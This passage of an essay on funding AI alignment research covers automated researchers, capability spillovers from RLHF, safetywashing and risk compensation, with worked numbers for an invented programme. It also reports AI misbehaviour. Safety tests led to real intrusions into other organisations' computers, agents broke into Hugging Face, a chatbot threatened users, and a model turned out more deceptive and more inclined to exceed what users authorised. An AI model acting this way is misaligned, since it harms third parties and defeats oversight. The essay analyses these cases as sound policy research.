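### When research costs $4 an hour

The alternative to funding a researcher may now be software, rather than another researcher as assumed so far. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude, the company's AI model, worked on a problem where a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. After five more days and $18,000, the nine copies had closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on one of its own full-size models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

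*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, covering ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, trying them and sharing the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the retrained model and rejected it if its general abilities had become significantly worse.

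Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods improved results on all ten failures and did better than the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

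That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' advantage also depends on the statistic used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

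The price difference between agents and humans is also smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training, and paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Even so, a funder could buy a great many attempts for the price of one salary.

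For some alignment work, this lowers the value of funding people now. If a problem has a good benchmark, agents may solve it soon after a human team would have, so funding the team may bring the solution forward by months instead of years. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 trials in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the results were similar. A funder might do better to wait and spend the money on computing power.

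Other alignment work becomes more valuable. Agents can't improve a score that nobody has worked out how to measure, so a researcher who turns a vague worry into a sound benchmark now gives agents a target for thousands of inexpensive attempts. Somebody also has to judge what the combined results show. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of the most important tasks, such as deciding whether good test results mean that a more advanced system is safe. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A thousand experiments run by copies of one model may also share the same flaw.

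Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, add that alignment can't rely on finding errors later, as science usually does, because an error might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system. If they are right, people who can check automated research will be scarce just when there is most of it, and these people take years to train. That is a reason to fund them before AI agents are good enough at research for their work to need checking.

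The August results don show how much work falls on each side. They cover failures that someone had already learned to measure, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In one early trial, a weaker Claude model retrained an unfinished version of a stronger one while optimising for a safety audit. The retrained model scored 65% on that same audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

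### The invented programme's additionality

The assessor of the £20 million programme now considers what would happen without it, assuming that the research would succeed. As before, all the figures are invented:

| Without the programme | Chance | Share of the benefit that is additional |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation funds the same team at the same time | 0.3 | 0 |
| Another team's version comes into use two and a half years later | 0.4 | 0.5 |
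| Nobody's version comes into use within the ten years | 0.3 | 1 |

(0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.5

Applied to the gross benefit of 1 basis point, an additionality of 0.5 leaves 0.5 basis points.

The assessor put a zero in the top row on the assumption that the foundation would spend the money it saved on something unrelated to AI risk. If it would fund equally good alignment research, that zero becomes a 1 and the additionality rises to 0.8. The assessor also assumed that the researchers would otherwise do work with no effect on risk. If a fifth of them would have done equally good alignment research elsewhere, with the same additionality, the programme's estimated effect falls from 0.5 to 0.4 basis points.

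Automated research could change the answer more than either of these. Suppose that agents would produce a version only six months later, and that the chance of nobody having one falls from 0.3 to 0.1, with the other 0.2 moving to the middle row. Additionality then drops to 0.16. That would be a fair estimate for training methods that agents can test against a benchmark, but it is probably too low for work on what to measure and how to check it. The invented programme does some of each, and the assessor keeps 0.5 for the whole. If the money is split evenly, however, 0.5 is right only if additionality is 0.84 for the work that agents can't do, so the funder has good reason to move money towards that work before signing the grants.

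At 0.5 basis points, the programme costs £40 million for each basis point of risk removed, before subtracting any harm that the research does.

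## How alignment research can speed up capabilities and misuse

An alignment project can achieve its aims and still make the world more dangerous. If it makes an AI system more useful, developers may earn more from that system and build its successor sooner. A capability spillover is an advance in what AI systems can do that comes as a by-product of alignment research. To subtract it from a programme's benefit, an assessor needs to estimate how many days sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of the research, and how much risk each of those days adds. Informed people can disagree widely about the number of days, as they did in a 2023 argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

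### The dispute over RLHF

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question isn't always a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly pick the better of two answers from the model. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

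Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that researchers can't do much about harder problems, such as systems that mislead the people rating them, until they have a basic method to study. More ambitious methods, including debate, use the same components. He thought RLHF had little effect on what AI companies earn, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.

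Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023 (another commenter thought this far too high). Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about what it did to the timing:

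| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar on the arrival of powerful AI | No special weight | 3 to 5 times that of other AI spending |
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

Much of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates, in weeks, comes from how much weight they gave each dollar of investment. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money would go more directly into building human-level AI than most AI spending does. Giving it three to five times the weight turns one or two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher than that,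 partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, so an assessor who wants the effect of RLHF has to multiply them by RLHF's share of that effect. If the share is half, Habryka's range becomes 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at "a few days", which excludes other people's contributions.

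The release date of GPT-4 gives a rough check on Habryka's range. Christiano thought that ChatGPT caused a stir because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have noticed when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, the rush of investment would have started about 15 weeks later without ChatGPT. Powerful AI would have been delayed by less than that, because research would have continued in the meantime. The top of Habryka's range therefore looks too high for the effect of releasing ChatGPT. This check does not limit the possible effect of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4.

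Evidence on RLHF's share arrived within weeks, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. One commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One chatbot and a guess about its training are weak evidence. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by the terrible ones. If so, Christiano could be right that imitation gives answers of similar quality but still underestimate RLHF's commercial value.

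The remaining question is whether RLHF would have been developed without the alignment researchers who worked on it. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He also remembered RLHF researchers claiming, when they explained why their work was valuable, that it would not happen without them.

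Assessors should watch for programmes that claim the whole benefit of a method but dismiss its harm as inevitable. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the programme gets credit for six months of extra safety and blame for six months of spillover. The discounts for what would have happened anyway may differ between benefit and harm, because companies will soon rediscover whatever makes money and may never rediscover the rest. An assessor who uses different discounts has to say which parts of the research companies would soon rediscover and which they might not.

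### Do small accelerations add up?

Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that obvious ideas can go unused for years, because few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and companies then began training models to use it.

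Conjecture also argued that because AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, a slight gain now could bring catastrophe significantly closer. But if capabilities double every year, a discovery that gives them a one-off boost of 2% brings every later milestone forward by only about ten days, whether it was due next year or in ten years. The discovery would have a larger effect only if it also raised the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors who keep investing. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had this kind of effect.

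Conjecture has a better point about many people making the same excuse. If a hundred researchers each speed up AI by three days, and each decides that three days don't matter, together they speed it up by about ten months. Nor can they all argue that someone else would have done the work anyway, since any one of them could take over another's work, but nobody would be left to take over if they all stopped. This matters more to a funder than to a single researcher, because a programme pays for many people at once.

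Conjecture concluded that anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment needs an overwhelming case, because money and prestige already encourage people to find plausible justifications. A funder that applied this standard strictly would probably have to reject a lot of useful experimental research. A milder standard seems right, under which applicants must make the case that a project helps on balance if it has an obvious commercial use.

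### Nielsen's objection to alignment as a goal

Habryka and Conjecture were mainly worried about lost time. Nielsen's objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025) would hold even if researchers had all the time they needed and learned to align AI perfectly.

Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is dangerous because of the power it confers, whether or not people keep control of it. ASI means systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task. Discoveries that help people are often closely related to ones that can kill them. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped to produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. If there is some cheap way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, ASI could find it quickly and make it available to people who would use it.

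An aligned system might refuse to help such people, but they could use a different system or remove the safeguards from one whose weights are public. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems with fewer restrictions, and can build them with the same techniques.

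He argues that alignment research makes AI more acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which brings in money and speeds up the arrival of ASI. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots. Companies pay for this sort of safety because it helps sell their products, so he calls it market-supplied. Nobody earns much by stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, so too little of that work gets done.

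Nielsen therefore thinks that it almost never makes sense for one more person to work on market-supplied safety. He wants people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

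Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, replied that if a single ASI ends up in charge of the world, then alignment is what to aim for, since everything depends on that system's goals. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making ASI safe, and that companies will do plenty of it. He also thinks that alignment work has probably sped up the arrival of a dominant ASI while making it less likely that there will be one at all, so it is hard to tell whether the work does more good or harm in Byrnes's scenario.

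Another reply is that an aligned ASI could decline to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle, and could help defend against people who develop them anyway, if its owners let it and rival systems aren't too far ahead. Alignment research also directly addresses a risk that doesn't depend on a recipe for ruin. If companies put AI in charge of power, water and food supplies, systems that turned against people could do terrible harm with ordinary equipment.

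*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that defences will keep up. Near-perfect safety takes precise effort and depends on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers, whereas simple, untargeted actions can do great harm. Even if AI helps attack and defence equally, each period in which defence falls behind adds to the total risk. This supports Nielsen's pessimism, but it counts just as much against the institutions and defences he would rather fund.

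Whether an alignment method does more good than harm depends largely on how much of the baseline risk comes from AI that disobeys people and how much from people misusing AI that obeys them. Suppose a method cuts the risk from disobedience by a fifth and raises the risk from misuse by a tenth (both figures are invented). If the 500 basis points of baseline risk are split equally between the two, the method removes 50 and adds 25, so total risk falls by 25. If disobedience accounts for only 100 and misuse for 400, the method removes 20 and adds 40, so total risk rises by 20.

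Nielsen's argument also creates a problem for the theory of change, because a method does no good until developers adopt it, but adoption is also how spillovers happen. A funder that pushes hard for adoption should ask what else developers would gain from the method.

### The case that alignment research rarely backfires

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave general reasons to expect spillovers to be small. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI. They aren't trying to accelerate it, so they do so inefficiently, and one more person adds little in a field where so many already work on the same things. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in 2017–2020, and guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. 0.3% of four years is about four days, and an ordinary project should speed up progress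 by far less.

He also doubted that holding back would gain much, because if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then rush to invest once they see what it can do. He expects most effective safety work to come when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level, so a slow start followed by a sprint trades valuable time later for less valuable time now. He compared holding back to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

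Conjecture answered that drawing out everything existing systems can do itself advances capabilities, and that nobody can tell beforehand which advances are safe. Each side has a point, but the argument depends on how sharply investment rebounds after a delay, and neither side measures that.

The average project matters less to a funder than the exceptions. Perhaps 59 of the 60 projects in The Alignment Project's first round will have no noticeable effect on the pace of AI, but it is hard to identify the other one before funding it.

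### What researchers admit on x-risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes an "x-risk sheet", a form with 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own paper. Eight cover how the work might reduce existential risk, six cover the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last leaves room for anything else. For one question, they must name a way the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks".

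The form rests on a comparison between two methods that improve a model's score on a safety test by the same amount, one of which also makes the model more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call that extra improvement a capabilities externality. More capable models can be safer or more dangerous, so they consider the method without this externality the clearer gain and want researchers to report both safety and capability scores. They gave RLHF as an example months before ChatGPT appeared, pointing out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on what users prefer can amount to making it smarter.

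They disagree with Christiano about whether safety researchers need to advance capabilities first. They think many neglected problems can be worked on without doing so, and that safety researchers can leave those advances to the rest of the field and use them later.

The paper includes completed sheets for earlier research. One covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had annotated to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments faster, the team had modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently. According to the sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research", but the effect was small because other tools gave similar speedups. The question brought out a spillover that few people would look for in the software behind a test of morals.

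In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied RLHF with several raters who had different areas of expertise. In a simulated walking task with artificial raters, always choosing the rater who knew most about the question raised the average score from 259 to 890. On their sheet, they wrote that gains from reward models "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk" and that such methods could let people with less expertise train advanced systems for antisocial ends. They expected these improvements to reduce risk on balance, but said they were uncertain. They added that the details of their project were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views on the matter.

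The answers vary widely in usefulness. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test for dangerous knowledge in AI models and a way to remove that knowledge. It acknowledges in its sheet that the test "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", which gives a funder a specific risk to ask about. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to steer a model through its internal representations, and its sheet includes a specific reason for expecting no broad gain in capabilities, which is that the method adjusts the behaviour of a fixed model. By contrast, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) gives an answer that would fit hundreds of papers, acknowledging only that it might hasten AI in the way that any comprehensive model of society might.

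One team did more than fill in the form. The sheet in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reads, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." A funder can encourage such omissions, but outsiders can't check what the researchers removed or who else has seen it.

All these sheets are self-assessments of finished papers, and researchers who want to publish have little reason to look hard for harms. Funders could get more from the form by requiring it with the application, while the plan can still change, and by having a reviewer with no stake in the project answer the question about hastening risk. Even then, the answers will describe harms without estimating their size.

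### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

Researchers who report that they have made a model safer usually point to a benchmark score, but the score may have risen because the model became more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that, on many common safety benchmarks, models with greater general ability or more training compute also scored better. A developer that reports its score on one of these benchmarks can pass off a gain in general capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

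An assessor can apply the same idea to the invented programme. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of general ability goes with one extra point on a test of instruction-following. The programme's method raises a model's test score from 70 to 74. If the model's general ability hasn't changed, all 4 points are a gain in safety. If its general ability has risen by 3 points, we would expect a score of 73 from the usual pattern, so only 1 point is a gain in safety.

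A property can matter for safety even if it correlates strongly with capabilities. A model that understands instructions better, for example, may well be safer. But companies will improve such a property without public money as they make models more capable, so research aimed at it probably adds little. Research can sometimes improve a correlated property without improving capabilities, however. Models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, but Hendrycks and Mazeika showed that some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

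A weak correlation with general ability proves less because, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges, it doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. A test graded by coin toss would be unrelated to general ability, but it would also be useless. An assessor still has to judge whether the benchmark is relevant to the harm the research is meant to prevent.

Tests of general ability often check whether an alignment method makes a model worse, as in the August 2026 experiment with automated researchers. This protects a developer from a method that ruins its product. A funder worried about spillovers would use the same tests to look for improvements as well.

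### Harm from safety tests

Safety work can also cause harm directly, without making any system more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that tests meant to assess the danger posed by AI systems led to real intrusions into other organisations' computers in 2026.

The victims of such accidents have not agreed to take part in the research, and a funder that counts only the risk of global catastrophe would overlook them. For any project that tests dangerous abilities, the assessor should ask who could get hurt if the test goes beyond its limits, who is watching while it runs, and who would pay for the damage. A published test can also do harm later, as the WMDP sheet recognises, so the funder needs to decide in advance which results to keep private.

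### The invented programme's spillover

The assessor of the £20 million programme assumes that it will bring dangerous systems forward by half a day, after allowing for what other teams would have published anyway. The assessor also assumes that each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or about 0.33 basis points a day. These figures, like the programme, are invented. The harm is:

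0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 basis points

Subtracting this from the 0.5 basis points left after adjusting for additionality gives 0.33, so each basis point of risk removed costs £60 million instead of £40 million. A day of acceleration also adds 0.33 basis points of risk, but the match is a coincidence. If the programme accelerated AI by a day and a half, the benefit would disappear.

Half a day is a lot for £20 million. Christiano thought that $10 billion of extra AI investment in 2023 might gain one or two weeks. At that rate, £20 million, or roughly $26 million, would gain between half an hour and an hour. If the $10 billion instead gained the 8 to 16 weeks that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, £20 million would still gain no more than about seven hours. The assessor's figure makes sense only if alignment research occasionally helps developers much more than ordinary spending does, as RLHF may have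 done. A 5% chance of a discovery that gains ten days, and a 95% chance of no effect, would average half a day.

The risk added by losing a day of research is at least as uncertain. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a year of alignment research reduces the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. That is close to the assessor's 1.2 points a year, but McAleese started from a risk of 50% and the funder starts from 5%. At 1.2 points a year, a delay of just over four years would remove the funder's entire risk, which seems implausible. If each year of research removes a fiftieth of the initial risk, as in McAleese's guess, losing a day adds 0.03 basis points to the funder's risk, and the programme's net benefit is 0.49 instead of 0.33.

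A delay may also do less good than either figure implies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that makes every later level of capability less dangerous. In this model, whether a delay reduces the total risk depends on what laboratories do with the time. The model assumes that a laboratory working at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. McAleese adds that waiting longer for an aligned superintelligence means facing other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, without its help. The funder's definition of catastrophe covers only events caused by AI, so the added risk from those dangers belongs in a separate row of its table.

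The assessor keeps the higher estimate of harm per day as a precaution. The resulting figure of 0.33 basis points still excludes misuse by criminals who might benefit from a more obedient system, which the assessor has not yet estimated. It also excludes the risk from developers who release riskier systems because the programme has made them feel safer.

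## How developers may respond by taking more risk

Developers who feel safer because of alignment research might release a more capable system than they otherwise would, or give it more freedom to act. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

The standard example is car safety regulation. In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1975 that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures have found little or no offset, although some may have been done before drivers had time to notice that their cars were safer. The evidence for a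 large effect is strongest in stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can decide who wins.

An AI developer in a close race has a similar incentive. For example, RLHF makes a language model more reliable, so a company may release a more capable model than it otherwise would. This downside is separate from capability spillovers, because the company could already build the more capable model and was holding it back.

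### When a safer system leads to more risk

Suppose a developer chooses the capability c of the system it releases, and each unit of capability adds a hazard h, so the total risk is h × c. The developer picks the c that maximizes its benefit minus this risk. It therefore adds capability until one more unit would bring a benefit equal to h.

If the benefit is ln c (the natural logarithm), one more unit is worth 1/c. The developer stops where 1/c = h, so it chooses c = 1/h. The total risk is then h × 1/h = 1, however small the hazard. Other benefit formulas give different answers:

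| Benefit | Value of one more unit | Capability chosen | Total risk | If the hazard halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln c | 1/c | 1/h | 1 | Capability doubles and risk stays the same |
| 2√c | 1/√c | 1/h² | 1/h | Capability quadruples and risk doubles |
| −1/c | 1/c² | 1/√h | √h | Capability rises by 41% and risk falls by 29% |

The outcome depends on how quickly extra capability loses its value to the developer. When the hazard halves, the developer adds capability until another unit is worth half as much as before. If that takes exactly a doubling of capability, the safety gain disappears. If customers keep finding uses for more capable systems, the developer more than doubles capability and the risk rises. If customers soon have all the capability they need, the developer stops before doubling it and part of the safety gain remains.

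These formulas assume that the developer can build whatever it likes and weighs all the harm. A developer that weighs only a tenth of the harm will choose more capability, so the risk will be higher in all three cases, but halving the hazard will change the risk by the same proportion as it does for a developer that weighs all of it. A developer that ignores the harm completely already releases the most capable system it can build. It can't respond to a lower hazard by releasing a more capable one, so halving the hazard halves the risk, and safety research keeps more of its benefit than it does with developers that respond by taking more risk.

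The effect can also change direction over time. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, almost nobody would fly, and crashes would kill fewer people than they do now. Early safety improvements made air travel and its accidents possible. Later improvements mostly saved lives, because an airline gains little by flying recklessly.

### What happens in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk when AI becomes safer. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, developed by Robert Trager and four colleagues, companies can accept a higher risk of disaster in exchange for a system that performs better. When a breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, they increase performance to outcompete their rivals, which offsets some of the safety gain and may offset all of it.

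In Modeling Cooperation's model, total safety starts to rise once companies reach a performance boundary, beyond which further performance is too expensive. Small safety improvements may therefore achieve nothing until enough of them have accumulated. Total risk can even end up higher after a safety breakthrough than before it, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the boundary.

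Risk rises more readily in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, and each may learn more about it in every round. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is perfectly safe. A disaster is a loss of 1 for each side. Losing the race is a smaller loss, which the draft calls enmity.

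In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one state starts ahead. What the states do depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster. The draft looks at the safest outcome that the two could settle on:

- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off until it catches up.
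- Above about 20%, both hold off while one is ahead, and they deploy the weaker version if they draw level.

Research that cuts the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16% makes the race more likely to end in disaster, but a further cut from 16% to 8% makes it less likely, because at 16% both states are already deploying everything they have. When enmity is higher, the states take more risk to begin with, and a safety improvement is more likely to help.

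The percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and the draft is about governments, so a funder shouldn't apply them to AI companies. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version so that states use it instead. Waiting would be hard for a public funder because it pays for research so that people can use it, and because developers who are already taking every risk they can would benefit from even a small improvement immediately.

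A funder that provides computing power faces a related problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In this model, subsidising one developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because it spends part of the subsidy on racing. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster less likely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can be careful without falling behind. Few public funders could pay for such a large subsidy or would want to choose the winner.

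### When one company leaves safety to another

A developer can also respond by doing less safety work of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on how safe the final product is. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises steeply as it adds more.

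Without regulation, the product in the example reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the product's safety level falls to 0.49.

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without the rule, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety. With the rule, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, who must bring the product to 0.49 anyway. The developer earns slightly less revenue but saves all its safety costs, so its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Under the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no minimum at all. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire this way however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

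The solution in the model is to regulate both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product becomes twice as safe and both make more profit than without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more but could not rely on it to do so.

If a public funder pays for a team to study deception by AI models, a company may move its own deception researchers to other work. The assessor can count this shift as part of the developer's response or as lower additionality, but not both.

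### The climber and the chalk

*AI Safety*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, makes a bleaker argument, which works even if developers don't respond at all. In its example, a rock climber is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would get higher before falling. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, because the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

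The argument is that safety measures for AI are like the chalk. Its premises are that AI is certain to fail at some point (a failure is an event that kills at least 10,000 people), that the failure will be worse if AI is more powerful when it happens, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If all this is true, and we shouldn't do things we expect to make the world worse, we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

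The paper considers three ways out:

- **Optimism** denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The paper doubts that safety can keep up.
- **Mitigation** accepts that AI will fail but tries to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. The paper answers that damage is much harder to undo than to cause, and that a measure which also delays the failure may make it worse.
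- **Holism** looks beyond the first failure. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI in the meantime might be worth it. If a disaster is coming whatever we do, we might as well prevent the smaller ones before it. The paper answers that institutions learn slowly, that the benefits are speculative, and that making AI seem safe may bring the disaster forward, as Nielsen also argues.

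The invented funder can take the first way out, at least for its own definition of catastrophe, since it puts the risk at 5% over ten years. But if it thinks some smaller failure is close to certain, it matters whether a small failure now would prevent a large one later. Some evidence suggests that small failures make developers more careful. OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and used the time to tighten its controls. A safety measure that prevented only minor incidents like that one would also remove the warning they give developers.

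The paper concedes that some safety measures also help when something goes wrong, as handles fixed to the rock give a falling climber something to grab. In alignment, the equivalent of a climber's chalk would be a training method that works on today's systems, leads developers to build more capable ones, and then fails on those. The hypothetical programme could easily produce such a method. Its chance of finding a method that developers adopt is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, and in three-quarters of those cases the method doesn't work on the systems that matter.

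### Two release decisions in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's training and release to strengthen its safeguards, and now considered those safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI released the model more widely, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

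This fits the idea that safeguards allow developers to release models. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model this capable, so better safeguards lead directly to a more capable model in public use. The year before, several developers had done something similar when they released models that might help people develop weapons. They added filters as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

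It is harder to say whether the risk went up or down. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If people make the same number of attempts, the risk from misuse rises only if a successful attempt does about five times as much harm with Astra as with Sol. That is possible for a model that can break into well-protected systems, though the limits on its cyber features make it less likely.

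OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model, saying on 28 September that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and obedience. OpenAI held the model back despite competition from Anthropic, which, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, launched a new model the same day.

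Here the alignment work consisted of tests, which change what the developer believes about a system's hazard but don't reduce the hazard itself. Suppose the benefit of capability c is ln c, and the developer thinks the hazard h is 1 when it is really 2. The developer chooses a capability of 1, and the total risk is 2. If a test reveals the true hazard, the developer cuts the capability to 0.5 and the risk falls to 1. The developer's response may therefore add to the benefit of funding good tests.

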